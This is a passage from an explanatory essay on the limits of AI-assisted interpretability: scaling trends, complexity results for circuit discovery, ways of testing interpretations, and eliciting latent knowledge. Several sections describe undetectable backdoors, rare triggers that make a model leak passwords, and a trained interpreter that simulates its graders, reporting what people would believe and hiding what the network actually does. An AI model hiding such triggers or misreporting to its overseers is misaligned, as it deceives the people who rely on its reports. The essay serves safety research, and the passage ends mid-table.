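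The company Guide Labs claims a more favourable trend. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained language models whose last step before the output adds up contributions from a list of concepts. The list has over 33,000 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones that the model learns on its own. Four measures of interpretability improved as training compute increased over a wide range. The largest model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

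One of the four measures is the share of each prediction that comes from the concepts:

$$\frac{|k| + |u|}{|k| + |u| + |e|}$$

Here $k$ is the contribution of the named concepts, $u$ is that of the unnamed ones, and $e$ is the remainder. Steerling-8B scored 0.876. But a model with $k = 1$, $u = 6$ and $e = 1$ would score about the same as one with $k = 6$, $u = 1$ and $e = 1$, although people could name the reasons for far less of the first model's behavior. An unfamiliar concept would also most likely end up among the unnamed ones.

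The other measures don't settle this. They test whether the model detects named concepts in text, whether the named and unnamed concepts overlap, and whether each named concept favours words that fit its name. None covers how the rest of the network, where most of the computation takes place, determines which concepts apply. The smallest models were also at a disadvantage because the list of concepts took up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights, compared with 4% of Steerling-8B, so some of the improvement may come from having enough room for the list.

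Madsen and colleagues separated the effects of size and training better than most researchers have. With the same total compute, larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping them apart, while models trained on more text were better at matching concepts to words. Neither made the models harder to interpret by these measures. This is good evidence that developers can keep part of a network readable as it grows, but it doesn't apply to networks that nobody designed to be readable.

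### Which grows faster?

What matters in the long run is whether the largest network an interpreter can read grows faster than the networks it needs to read. Suppose an interpreter can read networks of $R$ weights today and needs to read networks of $N$ weights. If $R$ doubles every $a$ years and $N$ every $b$ years, the interpreter catches up after

$$t = \frac{\log_2(N/R)}{1/a - 1/b}$$

years, provided that $a$ is smaller than $b$. Otherwise it never does. For example, let $R$ be 100 million and $N$ a trillion, a gap of about 13.3 doublings. If $R$ doubles every six months and $N$ every year, catching up takes about 13 years. If $R$ doubles every four months, it takes less than seven.

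The largest networks have grown quickly. GPT-2 XL had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and leading models now have trillions by a rough estimate, though companies rarely publish the figures. If a leading model has 1.5 trillion, the number has doubled about every eight months on average. But size is an imperfect measure of how hard a network is to interpret, because models also become more capable without growing.

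There is no comparable figure for interpreters. Kundu measured the cost of reading on only one date, with one model. Liu and Yang's limit for Astra without tools is also a single observation, and they never reached a limit when Astra had a calculator. Newer models are better than older ones at naming the games that small networks play, but those networks stayed the same size, so the improvement doesn't show how $R$ has changed.

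It's easier to track the size of the networks people can apply their tools to. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues worked with a layer of 512 neurons. Google's Gemma Scope 2, a 2025 collection of sparse autoencoders and similar tools, covers models with up to 27 billion weights, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). This is fast growth, but listing a network's features is very different from knowing what the network does with them.

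Of these studies, only the GPT-4 labelling project varied both the interpreter and the subject network. Explanation scores rose slowly as the interpreter became more capable and fell sharply as the subject network grew. By that measure, interpreters in 2023 weren't improving fast enough to keep up with larger networks. But they had to describe each neuron in a short phrase and couldn't run experiments, so the result may not hold for an agent that can write longer descriptions and run experiments.

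Counting components gives some reason for optimism about the amount of interpretation work, but not about how hard a network's concepts are to understand. In Madsen and colleagues' experiments with ordinary language models, the optimal number of weights grew roughly as training compute to the power of 0.53. Doubling a network's width, which quadruples its weights, would therefore require about 14 times as much training compute, while the number of groups of three neurons would grow only eightfold. If examining each group always took the same amount of compute, a developer that spent a fixed share of its training compute on interpretation could keep up with the growth in such groups. However, the developer would still need enough compute to examine the first network, and many computations involve far more than three neurons.

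An interpreter may not need to read the whole network. To find a learned objective, it might need only the part that compares possible actions, if the network has such a part and the interpreter can find it. No one knows how the size of that part changes as networks grow.

Researchers could directly measure whether AI interpreters keep up as networks grow by planting the same objective in networks of, say, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion weights. They would then give each new generation of interpreters the same time and tools to find it. The largest network in which each generation succeeds would be a rough estimate of $R$. AuditBench already has models with planted behaviours, but all 56 are versions of the same 70-billion-weight network.

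## Are there limits that no interpreter could overcome?

Even an interpreter that kept pace with growing networks would have limited time to compute, and anything it told people would have to be short enough for them to read. These limits put some things out of reach of any interpreter, however capable.

### A puzzle in the weights

Suppose somebody is planning a party for up to four guests, Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan. At least one of Ann, Bob and Cat has to come. If Ann and Cat both come, Bob must come too. If Bob comes, so must Cat or Dan. Let a, b, c and d be 1 for guests who come and 0 for those who don't. A network with three middle units can count how many of the three rules a guest list satisfies:

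$$y = 3 - \text{ReLU}(1-a-b-c) - \text{ReLU}(a+c-b-1) - \text{ReLU}(b-c-d)$$

Each middle unit outputs 1 if the list breaks its rule and 0 if it doesn't:

| Guests | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann and Cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bob and Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Does any guest list satisfy every rule? With four guests, an interpreter can try all 16 lists, and 10 of them work. But each extra guest doubles the number of lists. At a billion lists per second, trying them all would take this long:

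| Possible guests | Guest lists | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | Almost none |
| 20 | 1 million | A thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 13 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

An interpreter could know exactly which rule each unit checks and still not know whether any guest list satisfies every rule. Even a computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more guests in the same time.

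There might be a cleverer method than trying every list, but an efficient one that always works is unlikely. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use a puzzle with the same structure to prove that deciding whether any input makes a network produce a given output is NP-complete. Anyone can confirm such an input with one forward pass once it is found. But an efficient method for always deciding whether one exists would also efficiently solve a huge range of other problems, including every logic puzzle of this kind. Computer scientists call problems at least this hard NP-hard, and most believe that no efficient method exists for them, though nobody has proved it.

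Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single middle layer, and for deeper ones whose weights take only three different values. The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Once an interpreter knows which of them are on, the network only multiplies and adds, and a standard method can quickly determine whether a suitable input exists. But the number of on-off patterns to check grows from 1,024 for ten units to more than 10⁹⁰ for 300.

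### Finding the smallest circuit

Circuits are hard to find for a similar reason. Even the layer of 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analysed how hard it is to find a small set of neurons that alone reproduces a network's output.

Deciding whether a circuit of a given size exists for a single input is NP-complete, and the problem is probably harder for a circuit that has to work on every input. The difficulty remains in shallow networks. Unless standard assumptions about computation are wrong, no efficient method can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

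Other questions about circuits are easy. An interpreter can efficiently find a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one essential neuron, though the circuit may also contain many unnecessary ones. The interpreter could switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes, which takes at most one forward pass per neuron. It's also easy to find neurons that are active on every text in one list and on none in another, so the limit leaves much of the work of labelling neurons unaffected.

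Adolfi and colleagues think that existing tools for finding circuits mostly solve these easier problems. This would explain why a circuit can look right on the inputs researchers test and then fail on others. Auditors can usually accept a circuit that is larger than necessary, but their inability to check a circuit efficiently against every input is a bigger problem.

### Facts with no shorter description

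Even with unlimited time, an interpreter can't give a short and complete account of every network. Suppose a network has memorised the results of 1,000 coin tosses and can answer questions such as "What was toss 417?" There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a complete account has to specify which one the network stores. Fewer than 2⁹⁸¹ different accounts can be written in 980 bits or less. The share of sequences that an account could shorten by even 20 bits is therefore less than

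$$\frac{2^{981}}{2^{1000}} = \frac{1}{2^{19}} \approx \frac{1}{524{,}000}$$

"This network stores the results of 1,000 coin tosses" is a true and useful description, but it leaves out the results. Similarly, saying that a language model has memorised thousands of phone numbers leaves out the numbers. Such omissions are harmless if the missing facts are harmless, but one of those facts might be the phrase that triggers a backdoor.

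The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to explain networks mathematically, expects a complete explanation of a trained network to be very long. ARC's *Competing with sampling* predicts that networks will generally contain structures too complex for people to understand fully. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as unreadable. A comment on the LessWrong post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* mentions an explanation of roughly a trillion parameters for a network with a trillion. Reading it at one number per second would take almost 32,000 years. Olah, by contrast, expected a complete explanation to be readable, like computer code. Nobody has a complete explanation of a large network that could show which view is right.

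Some facts about a network may also have no explanation. ARC gives the example of a program that receives 100 bits but uses only the first ten, and happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. An interpreter can discover that only ten bits matter, but it has to find the 49% by trying the combinations and counting, because there is no reason behind it.

### Are trained networks as hard as the worst case?

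NP-hardness means only that any efficient method will fail on some networks, and those may be networks nobody would ever train. In practice, programs called SAT solvers handle many large logic puzzles reasonably well. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some questions about circuits into puzzles that these programs can work on. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say that the evidence so far "speaks against this". Their evidence is that existing tools give inconsistent results, which flaws in the tools could also explain.

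*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who trains a network in certain ways can plant a backdoor that can't be detected efficiently, even with full access to the weights. This limit would apply to a superhuman interpreter as much as to a person.

But this doesn't apply to every kind of function. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that a defender can efficiently detect backdoors in any class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. The proof requires every function in the class to be learnable, and nobody has shown this for the functions that large networks can compute. So the result doesn't guarantee that a defender can efficiently detect backdoors in a large trained network, even though that network was learned from examples.

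Ordinary training can also hide things well without an attacker. In one set of experiments, researchers trained small networks to answer "yes" to 16 secret strings of zeros and ones and "no" to all others. They tried to recover the secrets by searching for inputs that produce a "yes", sometimes starting from patterns in the weights. When half the training examples were secrets and the rest were random strings, the best methods recovered an average of 9.5 or more of the 16, even from networks with three hidden layers.

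When the training also included near misses, which differ from a secret in only a few places, the best methods still recovered at least 12 secrets from networks with one hidden layer. But they recovered no more than two from networks with three hidden layers, and for some designs they did about as well as random guessing. Training on near misses made the networks stop responding to partial matches, so their outputs no longer showed whether a search was getting closer to a secret.

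The researchers also trained a model to read the secrets from the weights of three-layer networks with 64-bit strings. It found 1.8 of the 16 secrets with 16 guesses and 3.3 with 1,024 guesses, while the best search found 1.7. The weights therefore contained some information that the searches missed, but the model couldn't extract most of it. These results don't prove that the task is impossible, so a more capable model might extract more. Anyone with the training data could look the secrets up.

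### Estimating how often something happens

An auditor may only need to know that a network would do something catastrophic on one input in a billion, even if the auditor can't find the trigger. ARC wants to estimate such probabilities from a network's structure, using explanations that a program can read, whether or not people can.

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions are met, and each is met on one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

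$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

An interpreter could estimate the three separate probabilities with about 3 million inputs, but would need around 10¹⁸ random inputs to see the catastrophe once.

This approach depends on there being structure to find. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* conjectures that sufficiently surprising behaviour always has an explanation. Its test case is a circuit that reversibly scrambles a string of bits. About a million 30-bit strings end in ten zeros. A random scrambling would turn about 1,000 of them into strings that also end in ten zeros. The chance that it would do this to none of them is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so if a circuit never does it, there is presumably a reason. For example, the circuit might flip every bit, which turns the ten zeros into ones.

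ARC conjectures that every circuit with this property has a reasonably short explanation that a program can check efficiently. The program is allowed to be wrong about 1% of random circuits, because requiring it to be right about all of them would make the conjecture contradict what most computer scientists believe about NP-hard problems. ARC says it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense if the conjecture is false. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) suggest studying a version of the conjecture in random neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They identify the activation functions for which the outputs of wide random networks are nearly independent, so that a striking pattern in the outputs would need an explanation.

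ARC has had its clearest success with untrained networks, whose weights are random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights alone. The method passes an approximate description of all the inputs through the network, layer by layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was sometimes as accurate as averaging the network's outputs on random inputs, with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also gave useful estimates for some events about 100 times rarer than random sampling could detect with similar computation.

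The method relies on approximations that can break down once training has given the weights more structure. ARC hopes to build up an explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself, but it hasn't yet done so for a realistic network. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, in earlier work on small language models, methods that used the models' internals did better than simple random sampling but worse than the best methods that didn't use them.

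### How much room is left?

These limits apply to any interpreter, but people are far from reaching them. Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each small circuit, and the proofs don't rule out an AI finding similar circuits in seconds. In chess, no efficient method can always work out who will win on boards of arbitrary size, but programs easily beat the best human players without solving every position. An AI could likewise outperform people at interpretation by doing well on the networks that developers actually train.

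A superhuman AI's advantage over human researchers would depend on the question. It might have no advantage with a cryptographic backdoor. For memorised facts, it could store and search an explanation that no person could read, but it would have to leave out most of that explanation when reporting to people.

A learned objective that guides most of what a network does should be easier to find than behaviour that only a rare input triggers, because it affects the activations on many inputs. It's much harder to rule out that the network pursues something else on an input nobody has tried. A superhuman interpreter might therefore correctly identify the objective behind almost everything a network does and still be unable to guarantee that there are no exceptions.

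## How can an interpretation be tested without trusting its author?

People may be unable to follow how a more capable AI reached an interpretation, but they can still test what it implies. The weakest tests check its predictions. These tests take little compute and work on networks of any size, but they miss many errors. The strongest tests use the interpretation to derive a mathematical guarantee, which so far has worked only for tiny networks.

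### Predicting new cases

A checker can test an explanation by using it to make predictions about inputs that its author hasn't seen. Explanation scores for neurons work this way, and they depend heavily on who picks the inputs.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI tested each explanation on the five excerpts with the highest activations and five random ones. The first five contain "2000", so the explanation does well on them. The mistake shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance that at least one of the five does is

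$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The wrong explanation will therefore almost always get a perfect score. A checker who wrote sentences about both years would catch the mistake immediately.

This is why the paper built its test sentences from the explanations themselves, and why many of GPT-4's highest-scoring explanations did badly. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence. Across the 300 explanations tested, original scores had almost no correlation with results on the new test (−0.1), but all 300 had original scores of at least 0.8, which left little room to rank them.

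An explanation also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the vague phrase "related to". Given the explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items", two checkers could disagree about whether mozzarella counts. The paper suggests that a programming language might be a better medium than English. An AI interpreter could write its explanation as a short program that outputs the predicted activation, and the checker would only have to run it.

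### High scores on random networks

Even an accurate explanation may not describe anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the trained and the random networks, and had a language model explain a sample of the features. They scored each explanation by how well a language model could use it to judge whether the right words in a text were marked.

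In many settings, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones, especially in the larger models. This is probably because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "lemon" that "the word lemon" explains accurately. When Heap and colleagues gave every word a new random representation each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

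Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks. They found a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different words. If $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on word $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "lemon" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to "lemon", "lime", "orange" and "grapefruit" has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random networks. Entropy is useful only alongside an explanation that predicts the activations, because features of pure noise also have high entropy.

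### One input in a million

Suppose one account of a customer-service model is that it always protects customers' data, and another is that it does so except on one input in a million, when it leaks a password. The accounts differ only on those rare inputs, so a checker can tell them apart only by finding one. By the earlier formula for random queries, the checker needs about 3 million random inputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

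Smaller tests provide very little evidence. Suppose a checker starts out thinking that the two accounts are equally likely, and never sees a leak:

| Random inputs tested | Chance of seeing no leak if the model does leak | Remaining probability that it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 million | 36.8% | 26.9% |
| 3 million | 5.0% | 4.7% |

After 100,000 tests without a leak, the checker has learned almost nothing about which account is right. But if the model answers 10 million messages a day, it will leak about ten passwords a day. The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones the model will receive, but someone who knows what triggers the leak can cause it whenever they like.

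### Changing the component

Predictions test what makes a component active, but not how it affects the network. A checker can test its effect by changing its activation and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested explanations with tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is". Suppose the explanation is that certain neurons represent the year. The checker runs the network on "The year after 2000 is", records those neurons' activations, and copies them into the run on the original sentence. If the neurons represent the year, the network should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

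On most of the tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons related to numbers were the exception. The team got much larger effects by choosing neurons whose activations closely matched the relevant words. The network therefore did contain neurons that mattered, but GPT-4's explanations were a poor guide to which ones to edit.

A failed intervention doesn't always refute an explanation, because other neurons may carry the same information. For example, the maze-solving network stored the cheese's location in several places. The team found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer, which could mean that the labels were wrong or that no neuron has much effect alone.

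A successful intervention can mislead too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing an autoencoder's features could change one fact in a language model without disturbing others. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72, while autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values, or kept close to them, scored 0.73. Some of an autoencoder's tens of thousands of directions will probably be good enough for an edit even if they don't match the features the network uses.

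But interventions make claims about rare behaviour much quicker to check. If an interpreter claims that a component detects the trigger for leaking passwords, the checker can switch that component on and see whether the model leaks a password. This takes one forward pass instead of 3 million. However, it works only if an interpreter has already found the component, so it can't reveal a leak that the interpretation leaves out.

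### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can also test the interpreter on a network containing a mechanism they already know, usually because they planted it. A good result supports the interpreter's method, which makes its claims about other networks more credible.

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They configured four kinds of sparse autoencoder with the correct number of features and the number to expect at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four kinds found only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. If the true features had not been known, the 71% would have looked like a reasonable result.

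They had found almost only the most common features, since rare ones account for little of the variation. This is the one-in-a-million problem again. An autoencoder can reproduce most of a network's activations and still have no feature for the phrase that triggers a backdoor.

The design of the autoencoder also mattered. When all features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered three out of 3,200 even though it reproduced about 67% of the variation. Real activations may not be made up of separate features in this way, so the best design might do worse on a real network.

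Researchers can test an interpreter without planting the answer if they can measure the answer by a method the interpreter isn't allowed to use. Kundu asked Opus 5.5 to find copying heads from the weights, then compared its answers with measurements from the running models. For the measurements, Kundu gave each model a random string of characters twice in a row. At each character in the second copy, a copying head attends to whatever followed the same character in the first copy. This kind of check works for attention heads because their function is clearly defined.

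### Did the reader use the weights?

An AI can also give a correct answer about a network without getting it from the weights. It might guess from the prompt or the network's shape, or recognise numbers typical of a certain kind of network. In November 2026, several researchers responded to the MIT experiments with controls designed to detect this.

The toy network from the beginning shows how two of these controls differ. Suppose its outgoing weights are 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 1, so that it outputs a − b. For inputs of 21 and 18, the output is 3. Swapping the two middle units along with all their weights doesn't change the output. Swapping only the outgoing weights changes it to −3, even though each layer still contains the same numbers.

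| Control | Effect on the network | What the reader should do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the weights | None | Do no better than guessing | The prompt gives away the answer |
| Shuffle the weights in each layer | Destroys what it has learned | Stop giving the old answer | The reader goes by the network's shape or by habit |
| Use an untrained network | It has learned nothing | Recognise that it is untrained | The reader makes up a purpose |
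| Reorder the hidden units with all their weights | None | Give the same answer | The reader depends on the order of the printout |
| Rewire the hidden units by moving only their outgoing weights | Changes the output | Give the new output | The reader recognises typical weights without following the computation |

Passing one of these controls can mean very little. Opus recognised all ten of Kundu's untrained networks, but these are easy to spot because standard software draws starting weights from a known range. Opus also named the right Atari game in 6 of 8 attempts after Kundu reordered the networks' hidden units, about the same proportion as before. Kundu considers this control close to trivial for Opus. Opus finds the important inputs by looking for large outgoing weights, and reordering the hidden units doesn't change the size of those weights.

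Shuffling the weights is a more demanding test. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* shuffled the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10, which cut its accuracy to about 8%, slightly worse than guessing. Opus still named CIFAR-10 as the training data, although its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. It noticed that the usual division between vehicles and animals was missing, but did not detect the shuffling. So its original confidence came partly from the weights and partly from other things, such as how common CIFAR-10 is.

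Shuffling a network's weights destroys superficial patterns as well as the computation. When a reader does much worse on shuffled weights, as Astra did with the game networks, the test can't show which of the two the reader relied on. Rewiring can show this, because it changes the computation but keeps many of the superficial patterns.

In *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, Kumar and Najan (2026) gave language models the weights of tiny networks that sort inputs into three classes, and asked which class each network would choose for particular inputs. A model that answered under the name GPT-6.1 Sol was right every time, whether the networks were in their original form, reordered or rewired. Without the weights, it was right 29% of the time. This shows that the model used the weights, but not that it resisted a shortcut, because the researchers found no shortcut that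 worked on these networks. They also couldn't confirm which model had produced the answers.

They therefore built networks in which a middle unit's incoming weights reveal which class the unit favours. A reader can use this shortcut and ignore the pairing between incoming and outgoing weights. A simple program that used the shortcut was right 93.5% of the time. The team then rewired the networks and tested readers on inputs for which the right answer had changed. A reader that relied on the shortcut instead of following the computation would keep giving the old answer.

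Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gave the new answer 87.5% of the time and never the old one. A smaller DeepSeek model gave the new answer 77.1% of the time and the old one 4.2%. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen did equally well with and without the weights, so there was no sign that it used them.

This is good evidence that the two models can follow a network's computation, but each network had only 67 weights, and in an earlier run Qwen used about 25,000 tokens per prompt. Predicting a network's outputs is also different from knowing what the network is for. Kumar and Najan also found no ordinary trained networks on which the rewiring test would be informative. In one collection of image classifiers, simple statistics of the weights predicted each network's accuracy. But almost any rewiring changed a network's accuracy by a similar amount, so a reader could have predicted the new accuracy without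 following the particular change.

### Proving a guarantee

All of these tests rely on a sample of inputs or networks, whereas a proof can cover every input. An interpretation can make the proof much shorter.

The original toy network computes the gap between a and b. If both inputs are between 15 and 25, each of its two middle units can reach 10. A checker who knows only this has to allow for both reaching 10 together, which gives the output a limit of 20. An interpreter points out that one unit computes a − b and the other b − a, so they can't both be positive, and the limit falls to 10. The checker can verify this claim from the weights, without trusting the interpreter or trying every pair of inputs.

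In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested their interpretation of 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. The team had worked out that the networks attend most to the largest number and copy it, and they used this explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value.

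One proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Suppose a network gives the right answer whenever its input contains the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. Then it must also be right when the input mixes several other numbers, because the result is an average of cases that all favour the right answer. The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Other proofs rely on more of the explanation and need even less calculation:

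| Method | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program, given the weights of any network of this design, never outputs more than the network's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on the actual weights. To check the guarantee, a reader has to verify the argument once and rerun the program.

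A checker can verify a proof without being able to find it. To find one, an author has to work out how the network functions, decide what to simplify and find which simplifications still give a useful guarantee. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, some of which guaranteed almost nothing. The checker only has to follow the steps of a proof that worked. If the author writes the proof in a formal language, a simple program can check every step, however capable the author is.

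A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, because the general argument holds for any weights. The strength of the guarantee is therefore a score for the explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can grade explanations from any source. In Gross and colleagues' experiments, proofs of the same length gave stronger guarantees for networks that the explanation fitted more closely.

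Useful proofs are hard to produce because they have to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. In the toy example, ignoring how two units are related makes the limit twice as high as it should be. If the same thing happened at each of 20 successive steps, the limit would be about a million times too high. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a single-layer network. When they simplified several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless, although the actual errors were small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Language models have dozens of layers, so this problem could prevent useful proofs even if an AI understood the network very well.

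An accuracy guarantee also allows some errors. A network guaranteed to be 95.3% accurate could be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million inputs, and the proof doesn't limit what the network does on those inputs. To rule out a failure on one input in a million, the guarantee would have to exceed 99.9999%.

Finally, a proof requires a mathematical definition of the property being proved. This is easy to write for "picks the largest number", but nobody has one for "tries to please its users". An author could instead prove a limit on how often a network agrees with a list of false statements, but a network within that limit might still flatter its users in other ways.

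## How can people check an interpreter that is more capable than they are?

A checker can apply these tests without trusting the interpretation's author, but someone still has to decide what to test and what counts as failure. That becomes harder when the author is more capable than any person. People couldn't repeat its analysis, and it might describe a network using concepts they don't have. They also couldn't assume that it reports what it finds, because its training may have rewarded reports that people like.

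### When two reports earn the same approval

Suppose developers train an AI interpreter to report the objectives of neural networks that control heating. People study each practice network, decide what its objective is, and reward the interpreter for agreeing with them. The interpreter might become a translator, which reports the objective that the network's computation actually uses. It might instead become a simulator, which predicts what people would conclude from the evidence they have and reports that.

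| Network | Actual objective | What people conclude | Translator's report | Simulator's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice network that heats cold rooms | Warm room | Warm room | Warm room | Warm room |
| Practice network that shines a lamp on the thermometer | High reading | High reading | High reading | High reading |
| New network that alters the thermometer's signal in a way nobody notices | High reading | Warm room | High reading | Warm room |

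Both readers get full marks on the practice networks. On the new network, only the translator reports the problem, and people would mark its report as wrong.

Mistakes in the practice grades make this worse. If people misjudge 20 of 1,000 practice networks, a perfect translator has those 20 answers marked wrong and scores 980. A perfect simulator repeats their mistakes and scores 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

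This is a version of a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence of actions, and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would also look good if somebody had swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering. Developers could use cases that people understand to train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the AI knows. But the reporter might only learn to answer with what people would believe after watching the video.

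Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to train an honest reporter and describe a plausible failure for each. For example, a person could tamper with the camera on purpose and supply the right answers, since they would know more about the trick than the people watching. This penalises a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an ideal observer who checks for every trick a person could think of.

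AI assistants could also teach people enough to recognise more tricks. But explaining something may take much more computing power than training a network that exploits it. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computing power than training one that can explain why they fold that way.

One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations with identical videos. The diamond is safe in one, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A reporter that simulates human observers would give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could give different answers in the two situations and still be wrong in both.

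### What feedback can't guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about a general version of this problem. The theorem covers training that depends only on a system's behaviour and does not favour one system over another that performs equally well. Such training may produce a system that simulates its graders even if they make no mistakes during training, as long as they would make one in some other situation. If the graders do make mistakes during training, and the system can learn to predict them, every system that earns the highest possible reward simulates the graders.

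For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of programs as working or broken but miss subtle bugs in harder programs. A model trained on those labels could learn to predict either which programs work or which ones the engineer thinks work, since both match the labels equally well.

The theorem shows what may happen but not how often. Christiano and colleagues also reject a training method if they can think of one plausible case in which it fails, so their argument doesn't show that ordinary training would usually produce a simulator.

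*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024) provides some more encouraging evidence. The researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations could usually still recover the right answer. But people could tell that the classifiers worked because they already knew the right answers.

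Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability methods to provide feedback based on more than behaviour. This doesn't help if the interpretability method is an AI trained on people's approval, since the theorem applies to that AI too. People need evidence that doesn't depend on their opinion of the report, such as an experiment on the subject network. In the heating example, the translator could point out which activations represent the thermometer's reading. A checker could then change those activations and see whether the network acts differently while the room stays the same.

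### Teaching grandmasters a machine's chess ideas

People know what rooms and thermometers are, but a more capable network may use concepts that no person has ever thought of. According to *ARC's first technical report*, the core difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge is mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the AI and the person use the same variables.

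The clearest evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The team compared each continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction $v$ in its activation space that satisfied

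$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$. Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of a rejected one. A direction that satisfies this may represent something AlphaZero was trying to increase, such as control of space. For ideas it was trying to avoid, the team reversed the inequality.

The team then tested whether each direction was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checking whether that version chose better moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the directions. The team also removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them too well, which left fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original directions.

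The surviving concepts could be tested without anyone naming them. Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
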